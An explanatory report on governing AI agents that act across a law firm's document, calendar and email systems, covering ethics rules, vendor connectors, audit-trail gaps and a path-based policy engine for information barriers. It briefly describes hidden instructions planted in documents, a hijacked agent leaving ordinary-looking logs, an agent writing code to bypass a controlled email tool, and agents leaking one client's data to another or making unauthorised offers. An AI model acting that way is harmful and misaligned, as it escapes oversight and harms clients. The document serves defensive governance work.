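# Governing AI agents that act across a law firm's systems

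## How an AI agent in a law firm differs from an assistant that returns one answer

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task a person has set. In a law firm, those actions might be searching the files, drafting a letter, changing a calendar entry or sending an email. A single-output assistant is a simpler tool that returns text to a person and takes no further action. Lawyers first got such assistants with ChatGPT and began to experiment with agents about two years later, at the start of 2025. Bar associations wrote their first AI guidance with assistants in mind. Governing an agent means deciding what it may do, checking what it does and taking responsibility for the result, and guidance about checking text leaves out much of that.

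### Models, tools and the way a firm keeps its work

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly, which enables it to answer questions, summarise contracts and draft letters. By itself it only produces text. To make an agent, developers give the model a list of tools and put it in a loop. The model reads the task and writes a request, such as one to open a certain file. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. Each action in another system is a tool call, and the ordered series of steps in one run is the execution path. The software that lets an agent reach another system is a connector. Suppliers now often build connectors on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard.

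Agents appeal to lawyers partly because a model working alone invents authorities, has no information about changes in the law since its training, and loses track of long tasks. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research and products, describes how agents address each weakness: tools let the model look up a statute instead of recalling it, planning breaks a large job into parts, and memory carries the facts of a case from one stage to the next. These features should make an agent more dependable than a model alone, but they also require access to the firm's systems.

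There is no agreed line between an assistant and an agent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and found competing definitions. Singapore's government acknowledged the lack of consensus in its January 2026 governance framework for agents and instead described features that agents commonly share. They plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal the user sets.

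A law firm organizes its work by client and then by matter, which is a single piece of work such as a lawsuit or a lease renewal. The firm bills and controls access to information by matter. It keeps its files in a document management system, which stores versions of each document and enforces the access rules. Some matters also have an information barrier, or ethical wall, which prevents people working on one matter from seeing confidential information from another. Firms designed these systems for people, who open files one at a time and usually know why they are opening them.

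### One lease proposal, answered twice

Suppose a law firm represents a company that rents a warehouse. The lease ends on 30 June 2027, and the landlord's lawyer emails a proposal for a new five-year term that raises the rent and shifts responsibility for roof repairs to the tenant. The tenant's lawyer has to reply.

With an assistant, the lawyer finds the signed lease herself, pastes it into the tool with the proposal, and asks for a draft. The draft may misstate the repair clause or cite a court decision that does not exist. She may also have pasted in information that the tool's supplier should not see. But she chose the documents, she reads the draft before anyone outside the firm does, and nothing happens until she sends it. If she is hurried, she can still miss a mistake, but a mistake in the draft has no effect if she discards it.

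With an agent, she types a single instruction to answer the landlord's proposal, and the agent takes six steps.

| What the agent does | What can go wrong | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the lease in the document management system | It opens an old draft, or misses a later amendment | Nobody at the time; the lawyer, if she later checks which version the reply rests on |
| Compares precedents, the earlier documents that the firm reuses as models | It picks up the rent that another client agreed with the same landlord | Perhaps nobody, since the figure looks like ordinary market knowledge; a log of opened files would show it |
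| Drafts the reply | It concedes a point that the client never agreed to give up | The lawyer, if the agent stops for her to read the draft |
| Files the draft | It saves the document to the wrong matter, where a different team can read it | A colleague who comes across it, possibly weeks later |
| Enters a deadline in the calendar | It counts from the wrong date or the wrong clause | Nobody, until the true date has passed |
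| Emails the other side | It attaches internal notes, or makes an offer without authority | The landlord's lawyer, before anyone at the firm |

Each step also relies on earlier ones, so an error can carry forward. Suppose a signed lease lets the tenant renew on the old terms if it gives notice six months before the end, but an early draft in the same folder says three months. An agent that opens the draft will correctly calculate a deadline from the wrong notice period, then email the landlord that the tenant has until the end of March 2027 to decide and put that date in the calendar. The real deadline is the end of December 2026, after which the tenant loses its option. A lawyer who reviews the email before it goes out will see a plausible date. To find the error, she would have to open the signed lease, which is the work the agent was meant to spare her.

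### What changes when the tool acts

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the most explicit account of why AI agents need different controls. It names five properties: an agent may take different paths on the same task, decides during the run which tools to use, takes a varying number of steps, may alter its own capabilities if it can run code, and hands work to other agents. The paper argues for these properties but reports no experiments. It compares agents with conventional software, which follows a sequence that a programmer fixed in advance, so some of the properties may not distinguish an agent from an assistant that returns one answer.

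A chatbot asked the same question twice can return two different drafts. An agent can also take different actions. Given the same instruction on two days, it might open the signed lease and stop on Monday, then open the draft, search three other matters and send an email on Tuesday. This undercuts the usual way a firm approves software, which is to test it, sign it off and let people use it. As Kaptein and colleagues put it, "there is no single behavior to verify." Tests can show how often an agent goes wrong but not what it will do next time, so some of the checking has to happen while the agent is running.

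The choice of tools and the varying number of steps are two aspects of the same difference, which matters in practice because of how much a person may have to review. Kaptein and colleagues have seen agents take anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands. A partner can read through six steps, but nobody reads thousands, and a reviewer who faces a long record under time pressure may approve it without reading much of it.

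Self-modification matters least in most firms today. In the paper's example, an agent writes its own small program for sending email and so bypasses the email tool that the organisation controls. The paper acknowledges that most agents in business use cannot run code without restriction, and a firm can withhold that power, though doing so makes the agent less useful. Delegation is harder to avoid. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes an example from a proposed ethics opinion that the Florida Bar published late in 2026. An agent with broad access that manages a lawyer's diary could assign other agents to review her email, record her meetings and notify the people attending. In the lease case, the agent might pass the search for precedents to a research agent with wider access and get back a summary that no longer shows which client's deal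 the rent figure came from.

The lease example shows two differences missing from the list of five. The first is that an agent's access persists. The lawyer using an assistant shows it two documents, but an agent has standing permission to use the document system, the calendar and the mailbox, often with the same access as the lawyer it works for, and it keeps that permission after the lease reply is sent. The firm then has to ask what the agent could have reached, rather than what the lawyer chose to disclose, as it would with an assistant. The North Carolina Bar Association has raised the same concern about agents in general, because they need several tools at once to work and each tool increases the exposure.

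An agent's act can also take effect before anyone reviews it. Staff can move a misfiled document back or correct a calendar entry if they notice the mistake. But the firm can't take back an email once the landlord's lawyer has read it, and if the agent accepted the rent in that email, the client may be committed to it.

The obvious remedy is an approval step, where the agent must wait for a person before acting. This would stop the unauthorised offer but do little about the borrowed rent figure, because the agent had already opened the other client's file by the time the lawyer saw the draft. Kaptein and colleagues argue more generally that approval checks whether a proposed action is acceptable, but not whether the agent's earlier steps already included a violation. They propose a formal model for judging each action against the steps before it.

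One can reasonably argue that these differences are a matter of degree. Many assistants already make tool calls to search databases before they answer. Ordinary office software has sent reminders and moved files unattended for decades. A junior associate also behaves much like the agent in the example: she decides how to do the task, carries early mistakes into later work, asks a colleague to look something up and sometimes sends an email too soon. Firms manage associates without a new theory of governance. In *Autonomous AI in Law Firms*, Maschke describes agents as another wave of technology, like cloud computing and electronic discovery, "no different, except that they can act without constant supervision." Even Kaptein and colleagues say that the objective is old, namely to get useful work out of automated systems while keeping the expected cost of violations tolerable.

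AI products lie along a range, and the important break comes where a tool can change something outside the conversation without a further act by a person. A careful reader can catch most errors in the output of a tool that can't do this, but with one that can, reading the output comes too late for some of them. A product that drafts and files but has no access to email is safer than one that can send it, so a firm does better to set its controls by what a tool can touch than by whether its supplier calls it an agent. Supervising an agent also differs from supervising an associate. An associate who opens the wrong client's file generally knows that she has done so and that it matters, and she works at a speed her supervisor can follow. *Who supervises the system?* (Meyers and Adler, 2026) observes that an agent has no license to lose and no judgment to train. Meyers and Adler, the chairman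 and the AI governance director of the law firm Akerman, conclude that a lawyer now supervises "a system of delegated decisions" rather than an answer.

### The duties that already apply

Each US state adopts and enforces its own rules of professional conduct for lawyers, mostly modelled on the American Bar Association (ABA) Model Rules. Four of these rules apply directly to the lease example. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which a comment to the rule says includes understanding the benefits and risks of relevant technology. A lawyer who does not know that her agent can send email falls short of this requirement even before the agent acts. Rule 1.6 protects information about a client's representation and requires reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access or disclosure, which covers both the other client's rent and the internal notes attached to the email. Rule 5.1 makes partners and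 managers responsible for having measures in place to ensure that the firm's lawyers comply with the rules. Rule 5.3 gives them similar responsibility for help from people who are not lawyers.

Rule 5.3 matters most for agents, but it fits them awkwardly. In 2012 the ABA changed its title from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance" and extended the comments to technology-based services, so the rule applies to software to some extent. But it is still built around the pace of human work. A supervising lawyer is responsible for a nonlawyer's misconduct if she ordered or ratified it, or if she knew of it while there was still time to avoid or limit the consequences and failed to act. An agent that drafts and sends within a minute may leave no such time, so protection has to come mainly from the rule's other requirement, that lawyers arrange reasonable safeguards beforehand.

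The ABA's ethics committee applied the rules of professional conduct to AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, which is still the national baseline. The opinion covers generative AI, meaning tools that produce new text or images on request. Lawyers who use it must understand what the tools can and cannot do, protect client information, communicate with clients, supervise, be candid with courts and charge reasonable fees. They must also verify the output independently, to a degree that suits the task. This verification requirement is sound for a draft letter, but it gives little help with a calendar entry that nobody thought of as output or a file that the agent opened without reporting it.

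State bars differ on how much they think existing ethics rules leave out. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use*, a 2026 formal opinion, holds that AI creates no new ethical duties and only applies existing ones in a new context. National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) interprets the opinion as covering emerging agents as well as generative tools. California's new guidance explicitly mentions agents, the New York State Bar Association approved long guidelines on AI in October 2026, and Florida's proposal awaits a vote. Alabama's position is easy to accept, because the lawyer remains responsible however much the software does alone, but it doesn't settle whether a firm's agent should be able to send email.

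### Adoption since 2025

In August 2024, a month after Opinion 512 appeared, the contract-software company Spellbook launched "Associate", which Epstein Becker Green's *Lawyers Meet Your New Partner* calls the company's first full-fledged legal agent. The two large legal publishers followed, Thomson Reuters with CoCounsel Legal and LexisNexis with Lexis with Protégé. Meyers and Adler cite both as systems that take in a matter, research it, draft motions and choose their own next steps. In December 2025 Akerman listed agents that monitor court dockets, assess the risks in a transaction, review documents in litigation and plan research, though it also cited a Bloomberg Law report that law firms lagged behind companies in using them. Raji and Bashir quote figures from the accounting firm KPMG that suggest companies were moving quickly, with the share of organisations that had deployed agents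 rising from 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third.

The newest survey to count agents separately from other AI in law comes from the Thomson Reuters Institute, the research arm of a company that sells agents. Less than 20% of legal respondents worked in organisations with widespread use of agents, compared with 43% in organisations that used a generative tool throughout (Warren, 2026, *Agentic AI following GenAI’s growth trajectory in legal*). About half were planning or considering agents. Across all the professions surveyed, including tax firms and government bodies, 15% of more than 1,500 organisations already used agents and nearly a third had no plans to (Furman, *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI*). The legal figure may understate use among large firms, which have adopted generative tools almost universally. Firms with 180 or more lawyers made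 up only 19% of the law-firm respondents (NY Daily Record, 2026). The data are also from early 2026, and products in this field change within months.

Hesitant lawyers in the survey most often cited a general fear of the unknown, followed by the need for careful monitoring. One lawyer at an American firm was content to prompt a tool and review the result, but said that an agent "removes oversight a step too far."

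Later surveys report higher numbers for broader measures of AI adoption. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* found in mid-2026 that 94% of 543 British legal professionals used AI. Ambrogi (2026), in *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?*, gives the same percentage for firms using or exploring generative AI, from a survey of more than 500 members of the International Legal Technology Association. Neither figure shows how many of those tools can take actions. The association's list of products on trial may indicate where firms are heading, since the top two both come from iManage, whose main business is the document management system itself.

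## Agents connected to the firm's document system

In 2026, outside AI agents became able to connect directly to law firms' document management systems. In January Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can read files, use other software and run tasks on a schedule. In February it added a legal plugin, a package of instructions for a particular kind of work. Shares in Thomson Reuters and other legal publishers fell sharply when the plugin appeared, although LawSites, a legal technology news site, later called it relatively modest. On 12 May, Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026) announced a larger release of more than 20 connectors to software that lawyers already use and 12 plugins for areas such as employment law, litigation and company acquisitions.

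Two of the connectors link to iManage and its competitor NetDocuments. NetDocuments had already promised customers on its advanced tier access through MCP from 1 April, and iManage unveiled its own MCP server on 14 May. Both companies told firms that existing permissions, information barriers and audit trails would apply to the agents. Following one request from start to finish shows how far that is true.

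### From the lawyer's instruction to the log entry

Suppose the lawyer with the warehouse lease uses Claude Cowork and her firm keeps its files in iManage. She signs in to iManage from Claude. iManage then issues a token, a digital pass that lets the agent act under her account without her password, and Anthropic stores the token in its own vault. By default, she has to sign in again after seven days. Until September 2026, iManage set that default at 365 days, and a firm that connected before then may still have that setting.

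She asks the agent to find the signed lease and any amendments and to draft a reply to the landlord. The model searches first. In the search tool's description, iManage tells the model to phrase the query "as if asking a librarian to locate an item", so the query might be "executed warehouse lease, with amendments".

iManage's server checks the request against the firm's settings, which determine whether Claude may connect and which tools this lawyer may use. It also checks her own access rights. If she can't open a document in iManage, the agent can't open it either, according to iManage's *Data security and privacy*. The server returns a list of matches, and the model chooses one and calls a second tool, fetch, which iManage's *Read tools* describes as one that "downloads and returns the text content" of a document. The agent can go wrong here without breaking any rule, because the lawyer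 has permission to open both the signed lease and the early draft. It also can't read past the first million characters of a document, which is several hundred pages. In a very long bundle, it would miss an amendment near the end.

Cowork sends the text from the document system to the model, which runs on servers outside the firm even when the lawyer starts the session on her own computer. Anthropic logs the agent's requests to each tool and the results. The session history is stored separately. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, the history of a cloud session is saved in the user's Claude account, while that of a local session stays on her computer, where the firm's administrators cannot centrally manage or delete it.

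Finally, iManage adds a line to the lease's timeline with the lawyer's name, the date and time, the version, and the channel ("iManage MCP Service").

### Testing the vendors' claims

Rai, NetDocuments' vice president of product marketing, writes in *NetDocuments Collaborates with Anthropic on Legal Industry MCP* that information barriers and access controls "apply automatically". This is a vendor's statement, but it is credible because the agent uses the lawyer's credentials, so the system denies the agent whatever it would deny the lawyer.

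*Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* (Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that connects an agent to its live databases and rejects proposed limits on access. An intern tells the agent that she is a board member preparing for a meeting, and it gives her a list of acquisition targets. If the agent had inherited the intern's own permissions, her request would have failed, because the system would have checked her account rather than relying on what she typed about herself.

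The vendors' second claim is weaker. Rai writes that "Documents never leave the platform", and iManage tells administrators that "your data never leaves iManage". The stored file does stay there, but its text goes to the AI tool. NetDocuments' own *AI & MCP Integrations* explains that the company's server delivers the content "as text" and that the firm's contract with the AI vendor governs what happens next. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers the information wherever it goes. A firm that relied on the vendors' claim could wrongly conclude that it had no new recipient of client information to assess.

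The audit trail covers only part of what an agent does. Among read-only tools, iManage's documentation lists timeline entries only for fetch, although iManage (2026) advertises that all AI access to its content is "fully logged". A search that returns forty document titles adds nothing to those documents' timelines, even though a title alone can reveal that a client plans to buy a competitor. iManage also does not track activity in folders or workspaces (the areas that hold a matter's files). The fields listed for timeline entries omit the lawyer's instruction and the name of the AI product, so a supervisor could see that a lawyer's account opened another client's lease but not whether the lawyer asked for it.

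The AI company holds the rest of the record. In *iManage unveils open protocol*, Cameron (2026), an independent analyst, asks whether a firm can reconstruct which documents the agent retrieved for each prompt and under whose permissions. He concludes that without the AI product's own logs, a firm has "half the audit trail". Anthropic offers the other half through its Compliance API, an interface for extracting records. In 2026, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that the API now returns prompts, responses and the content of tool calls from Cowork sessions. The company said this closed a gap, so firms that adopted Cowork early worked for a time without that record. They can't recover it because, according to Anthropic's training page *Visibility*, the system captures transcripts of sessions on staff computers only while the API is switched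 on. The transcripts are sensitive because they contain client documents and an opponent may ask a court for them.

### What inherited permissions leave open

A permission check establishes whether a user may open a document, not whether her current task requires it. Many lawyers can open far more than they need, particularly in firms that restrict access to a matter only when there is a known conflict. That was tolerable while people did the searching, because a lawyer with access to 50,000 documents might open twenty in a day, but an agent has no such limit. One iManage tool lists up to 100 items in a folder at a time, and its description includes an instruction to repeat the call until the model has them all. NetDocuments promotes its advanced tier as a way for agents to search and retrieve "at scale".

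The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls for strict adherence to this principle. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Taken literally, this advice would keep agents out of client files. A cautious firm could begin by connecting agents to its bank of standard forms, after removing the client details.

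iManage has built some of the controls that least privilege requires. iManage's *Managing and adding MCP access policies* explains how administrators can set different rights for each AI product, user and group, and how they can switch on individual tools. These policies govern what kind of action an agent may take. They don't confine it to one matter, so an agent with permission to search and fetch can still reach everything its user can.

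A firm can come close to such a limit by allowing only the fetch tool. The agent then can't search for documents on its own, so the lawyer has to give it each document's identifying number. In NetDocuments' standard tier, the user similarly selects the documents to share from a picker. Either arrangement lets the lawyer decide which documents the tool can read, as with a single-output assistant, but she has to find the lease herself.

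Another gap arises when permissions change during a session. NetDocuments says it enforces permissions at every call, which avoids a weakness the cyber agencies describe, where a system checks rights once at start-up and keeps relying on the outdated result. If the firm puts up an information barrier at noon, the agent's next request for a document behind it should fail. But the text the agent fetched at eleven is still in the session, and the document system cannot remove it.

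The risk grows when one session uses several connectors. Rai presents Claude's ability to work across the document store, the web and email in a single request as an advantage. iManage can confirm that the lawyer may read a file, and the mail system that she may send a message, but neither checks whether the file's contents belong in that message, so the agent can do something forbidden through two permitted steps. A firm can use Anthropic's network settings to limit the internet addresses that Cowork's code may reach, but those limits don't apply to MCP connectors. An outsider can also exploit the missing check by hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads.

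Memory can carry information between matters even when the agent opens no file. Anthropic describes its Projects feature as a lasting workspace that retains precedents and earlier drafts across every conversation. This is useful if each matter has its own project, but a property lawyer might reasonably keep one project for all her lease renewals. The agent would then have access to the rent one client agreed when drafting for another. Barriers in iManage would not stop this, because the agent makes no request to iManage. Cowork does not let a firm's administrators restrict who creates projects, so for now protection depends on staff following the firm's rules about projects.

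iManage turns off the tools that can change records by default, for good reason. When an agent moves a document, iManage by default changes the document's security settings to match the new folder, so a misfiled draft can become visible to another team at once. Thomson Reuters took a narrower approach with HighQ, its platform for sharing files. Thomson Reuters' *Supported tools* rules out uploading, moving, deleting and sharing through the connector.

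Anthropic requires legal connectors in its directory to get explicit confirmation from the user before any irreversible or high-consequence action. In practice, whether the user is asked depends on how the connector works with the app running it. Relativity, which sells software for reviewing evidence in litigation, built a prompt that asks the user to confirm before an agent creates, edits or deletes certain records. Relativity's *Anthropic Claude* warned in June 2026 that the prompt did not appear in Cowork or in Claude's web version, where such actions ran immediately. Cowork has its own approval step, which by default asks users in each task to approve tools that can make changes. A firm should test both steps on a dummy matter before assuming that users will be able to refuse an action.

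### Whose identity the agent uses

Many of these gaps arise because the agent acts under the lawyer's identity. iManage requires this of its agent, which has to run "in the user context". The agent can then access only what the lawyer can, but that may be far more than the task needs. Her name on every log entry makes responsibility look simple, but it doesn't show that she made the choice. The cyber agencies describe an attacker who takes over a trusted agent and leaves audit logs that look legitimate, and an honest mistake would look just as ordinary there.

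The difficulty increases when the agent works unprompted. Legal Futures' *From chat to Cowork* (2026), an article by the head of an IT supplier to law firms, distinguishes a single task from a standing mandate, such as keeping a client briefed on a matter. An agent with a standing mandate may open files under a lawyer's name when she is not working.

A firm could give the agent its own identity with limited rights. A lease agent, for example, might have access only to one client's property matters and the approved precedents. The log would show which actions were the agent's, and the firm could shut it off without locking anyone out. The firm would also have to name a person responsible for the agent. If lawyers share the agent, anyone who can instruct it can use its rights, including a lawyer whom an information barrier is meant to keep away from those files. Security specialists call this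 the confused deputy problem.

In the better design, the agent identifies both itself and the person it is working for, and the system opens only documents that both may see. A partner with access to 5,000 matters who runs the lease agent gets documents only from the few matters that the agent may use. A colleague behind an information barrier who runs the same agent gets nothing from the protected matter. The log names both the agent and the user, so a supervisor can tell what the partner opened herself from what the agent opened for her.

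Official work is moving in this direction but has not produced a finished guide. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The project would help systems tell agents from people, link each agent to the user who delegated the work, and record actions against the agent's own identity. The paper leaves the hardest questions open for public comment, including how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need, and how to judge the sensitivity of information an agent has gathered from many sources and whether its user may see the combined answer.

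NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a conference talk that one of the paper's authors gave in November (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The demonstration was still being planned. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites more. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI". Firms that connect agents now therefore have to work with the identity controls their suppliers provide.

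### The suppliers behind one connector

The lawyer sees a single conversation with Claude, but several companies may handle the client's information. A firm should question each company before it turns on the connector.

| Supplier | Part in the lease request | What the firm should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Document system | Checks permissions and sends the text | Which tools can change records? Which calls does it log, and can the firm export the log? |
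| AI company | Runs the model, holds the token and stores session data | How long does it keep retrieved text, who may read it, and can the firm delete it? |
| Cloud provider, if the firm reaches the model through one | Hosts the model and any data it retains | Where is the data, and do the firm's monitoring tools cover these sessions? |
| Makers of other connectors in the session | Receive whatever the agent sends them | What do they keep, and do they pass it to anyone else? |
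| Authors of plugins | Write instructions that the agent follows | Who reviewed the plugin, and who approves updates? |

A vendor's data retention terms can change after a firm has signed. Some organisations had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their prompts or outputs. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June 2026, they must accept 30 days' retention to use its most capable class of models, which includes Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says that its staff can't read the material by default, but that a small group of approved reviewers may do so in cases such as a flag from its safety systems. Cowork customers on the Enterprise plan saw no change, because Anthropic already retained their data. But a firm that had built its own agent under a no-retention arrangement, and had told clients that their data wasn't retained, would have to correct that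 statement before using these models.

The maker of a connector can also add or change tools without resubmitting it to Anthropic, which schedules no further review. Claude picks up the new tools the next time it connects. In its directory entry for *iManage Work*, Anthropic warns that it cannot verify that developers' tools will work as intended or stay the same. The entry lists fourteen tools, none of which appears to alter a record, but iManage's own documentation describes seven more that can, which an approval based on the directory would have missed. Firms need to check the list of tools regularly and keep new ones switched off until someone has reviewed them.

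Cameron asks whether the agent receives the original document or a version that the vendor's own AI has already interpreted. If it receives an interpretation, any mistake in it passes to the agent, and the lawyer who checks the draft can't see where the error began. iManage's fetch tool returns the document's text. NetDocuments says that its Legal Context Graph, a map of the relationships between matters, documents and people, "powers every connection", so its customers should ask which parts of an answer come from the graph.

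One supplier's AI product can also depend on another's. LawSites reports that Thomson Reuters rebuilt CoCounsel Legal on Anthropic's technology and that Claude can now call CoCounsel as a tool. A request might therefore go from Claude to Thomson Reuters and back to a Claude model, under two sets of terms. The list of approved AI products can also be unclear. NetDocuments tells customers that access is limited to Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, but elsewhere on the same page it lists Perplexity as available.

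The contracts leave the firm responsible for much of this work. iManage promises that "legal defensibility is maintained without additional tooling" in a press release that Legal Futures published as *iManage MCP Server is now available to connect governed knowledge*. But iManage's *Configuring MCP settings* says that administrators must accept a disclaimer before they can open the MCP settings, and that it covers the firm's responsibility for choosing the AI products, handling the data and validating the output.

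## An information barrier crossed by two permitted steps

Because connectors check each request separately, an agent can leak a client's information through two permitted steps. In their March 2026 proposal, Kaptein and colleagues argue that such violations arise from the sequence of steps, so governance should apply to the execution path.

### One agent, two bidders

Kaptein and colleagues use the example of a financial institution whose advisory and trading sides must not share information about pending deals. A law firm has the same problem when it acts for two companies bidding for the same target. Suppose Linden and Marlow both want to buy a packaging manufacturer. Each has agreed to let the firm act for the other, with separate teams and an information barrier. The firm's corporate department runs a single drafting agent under its own account. Because the agent serves both teams, it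 can open both matters.

On Monday, a lawyer for Linden asks the agent to check the arithmetic in a valuation memo that shows Linden would pay up to £212 million. The agent keeps a note in its memory that a packaging manufacturer was recently valued at £212 million. On Tuesday, a lawyer for Marlow asks for a draft offer letter, and the agent suggests a price of £215 million. The agent had permission for both steps and neither lawyer opened anything from the other side, but Marlow is about to outbid Linden using Linden's own figure.

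### The path and the policy function

In the model, a path P is a sequence of steps s₁, …, sₙ, each with a type, an input and an output. There are three types because their risks differ. A call to the language model has an unpredictable output. A tool call reads, changes or sends particular data. A delegation to another agent starts a second path, which carries both kinds of risk.

A policy is a rule written as a function. Before each action it takes four inputs and returns a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the action would violate the rule:

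πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s∗, Σ) → [0, 1]

| Symbol | Meaning | On Tuesday, in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose and owner | The corporate department's drafting agent |
| Pᵢ | The partial path: the steps completed so far in this task | The model has read the request and planned the letter |
| s∗ | The proposed next action, with its type and input but no output yet | Opening Marlow's instructions |
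| Σ | The state of the organisation: shared facts that one agent's path may not contain | A flag that this agent has read documents from Linden's side |
| πⱼ | Policy number j in the firm's set | The information-barrier policy, which returns 1 |

The example depends on Σ because Monday's reading happened in a different task and so isn't in Tuesday's path. Kaptein and colleagues describe Σ as a ledger with entries for each active task, so a firm would have to keep Linden's flag after Monday's task ended, for at least as long as the agent keeps its memory.

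A policy must always return the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can later recompute the result and see why the system allowed or stopped an action. This means a policy can't just leave the decision to a second language model. The system can still use such a model, but the model's output counts as another step in the path.

The policy engine is the software that intercepts each proposed action, runs the policies and maintains Σ. It combines the results of all k policies into one score for the step:

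vᵢ = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₖ)

If one policy returns 0.3 and another 0.2, the chance of violating neither is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the score is 0.44. A decision function, δ, turns the score into an intervention. The engine can let the action pass, or block it and end the task as a failure. It can also steer the agent by pausing to add a reminder to the model's input or to ask a person for approval.

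An engine that blocked everything would prevent every violation, but also all useful work. Kaptein and colleagues therefore give each task a utility, u, for the value of the work done, and a terminal score, vₜ, its score at the last step. The aim is to maximize the expected total of u across the whole fleet of agents while keeping the expected total of vₜ at or below a limit, B, which they call the risk budget.

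### Four controls on the same two steps

The firm could use a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every task, to forbid the agent from using one client's information for another. The model would then be less likely to suggest £215 million. But it may not recognise the figure in its memory as Linden's, and then the prompt would not stop the letter.

An access rule checks separately whether the agent may read Linden's memo and whether it may draft for Marlow, and allows both. A content filter scans the text of individual steps for items such as names or account numbers. It could catch a letter that mentioned Linden, but a price of £215 million looks normal in an offer letter.

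The path-based rule applies earlier. When the agent reads the memo, the engine sets a flag in Σ. When the agent then tries to open Marlow's instructions, the barrier policy returns 1 and the engine refuses, so the agent never produces a draft to check. The engine doesn't need to work out where a figure came from, but for the same reason it would stop the agent from correcting a typo in Marlow's confidentiality agreement. The rule works only if someone has tagged the memo as belonging to Linden's side.

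Kaptein and colleagues use this comparison to place the older controls within their model. An access rule is a policy that considers only the agent and the type of action. It returns 0 if the action is on the agent's permitted list and 1 if it isn't, whatever Pᵢ and Σ contain. A prompt only changes which paths the model is likely to take. They call it "not a case at all" because it returns no probability and blocks nothing. They still recommend keeping prompts, access rules and filters as layers of defence, since each removes some violations with little overhead.

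Access rules are stronger than the two-bidder example suggests. The firm could give each team its own agent with its own memory, and an ordinary access rule would keep Linden's figure away from Marlow. When the firm knows about a conflict in advance, this is simpler and safer than a policy engine. This arrangement fails if Marlow becomes a client a month after a shared agent has read Linden's files, or if both teams' agents pass work to the same research agent.

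Rules that depend on earlier access are also much older than AI agents. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024) re-examines a 1989 security model that Brewer and Nash based on the "Chinese Walls" of the financial sector. Under this model, a user may open either of two competitors' files, but then can't open the other's. *A decidable policy language for history-based transaction monitoring* (2009) writes the same rule as a condition on a user's access history. Kaptein and colleagues allow for such exceptions when they say that access control ignores the past "at least in most implementations". The rule suits lawyers better than agents. A lawyer who has read Linden's memo can't forget it, so a lasting bar makes sense, but an agent can start again with an empty memory, and a rule attached to its identity would then keep blocking it for no reason.

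### Expected violations across a fleet

The numbers in this example of the risk budget are invented. Suppose a firm's agents complete 2,000 tasks in a month.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Terminal score, vₜ | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work inside one matter | 1,900 | 0.001 | 1.9 |
| Email outside the firm after reading confidential files | 90 | 0.02 | 1.8 |
| Work for one bidder after reading the other's files | 10 | 1 | 10 |
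| Total | 2,000 | | 13.7 |

If the firm sets B at 5, it is well over its limit. Blocking the ten tasks that cross the barrier brings the total down to 3.7, if a blocked action counts as no violation. Kaptein and colleagues are unclear about this, because they also say that a task stopped partway keeps the score of the step at which it stopped. Blocking the 90 emails as well would prevent another 1.8 expected violations but stop 90 tasks, or 50 for each violation avoided, so the firm would probably let the emails through.

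The answer is very sensitive to the smallest number in the table, the 0.001 probability for routine work. If the true probability is 0.005, routine tasks alone produce 9.5 expected violations, and the total after blocking the ten tasks is 11.3, more than twice the budget. A compliance officer could not tell 0.001 from 0.005 by judgment.

Using the score at the last step can also miss earlier risks. Suppose an agent sends a risky email and then makes a harmless calendar entry. The policy function evaluates whether the next action is a violation, so the calendar entry could score zero and the total would omit the email's risk. A firm would have to write its policies so that an earlier violation still counts at later steps.

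A misfiled note and a leaked bid also each count as one violation under the budget. Kaptein and colleagues say that a firm can give each kind of violation its own weight. Even so, a firm might tolerate an expected two misfiled notes a month, but it could hardly justify leaking Linden's valuation by saying that the leak was within budget. Confidentiality duties like this one need an absolute rule, and the probabilities are useful mainly for lesser risks.

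### Where the probabilities come from

Kaptein and colleagues have no experimental results, and they call calibration the central open problem. A policy that returns 0.7 should be right about 70% of the time. Checking this requires a large set of past runs in which people have marked the real violations, and no large enough set exists. The policies in the working system they describe score how serious a concern is, so adding the scores would not give an expected number of violations.

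That system belongs to Kyvvu, a Dutch company where Kaptein and Khan work. Kyvvu calls its engine the paper's reference implementation. IO+'s *Keeping AI agents in check* (2026) reported in August that the company had raised €1 million and that Dutch financial, insurance and healthcare organisations were already using its product. The article reports that each check takes under a millisecond, but gives no figures for violations prevented or proper work blocked. It also describes the product as sitting inside the agent. A buyer should ask whether the agent could run without calling the product, because Kaptein and colleagues hold that only a check the agent can't skip provides verifiable guarantees.

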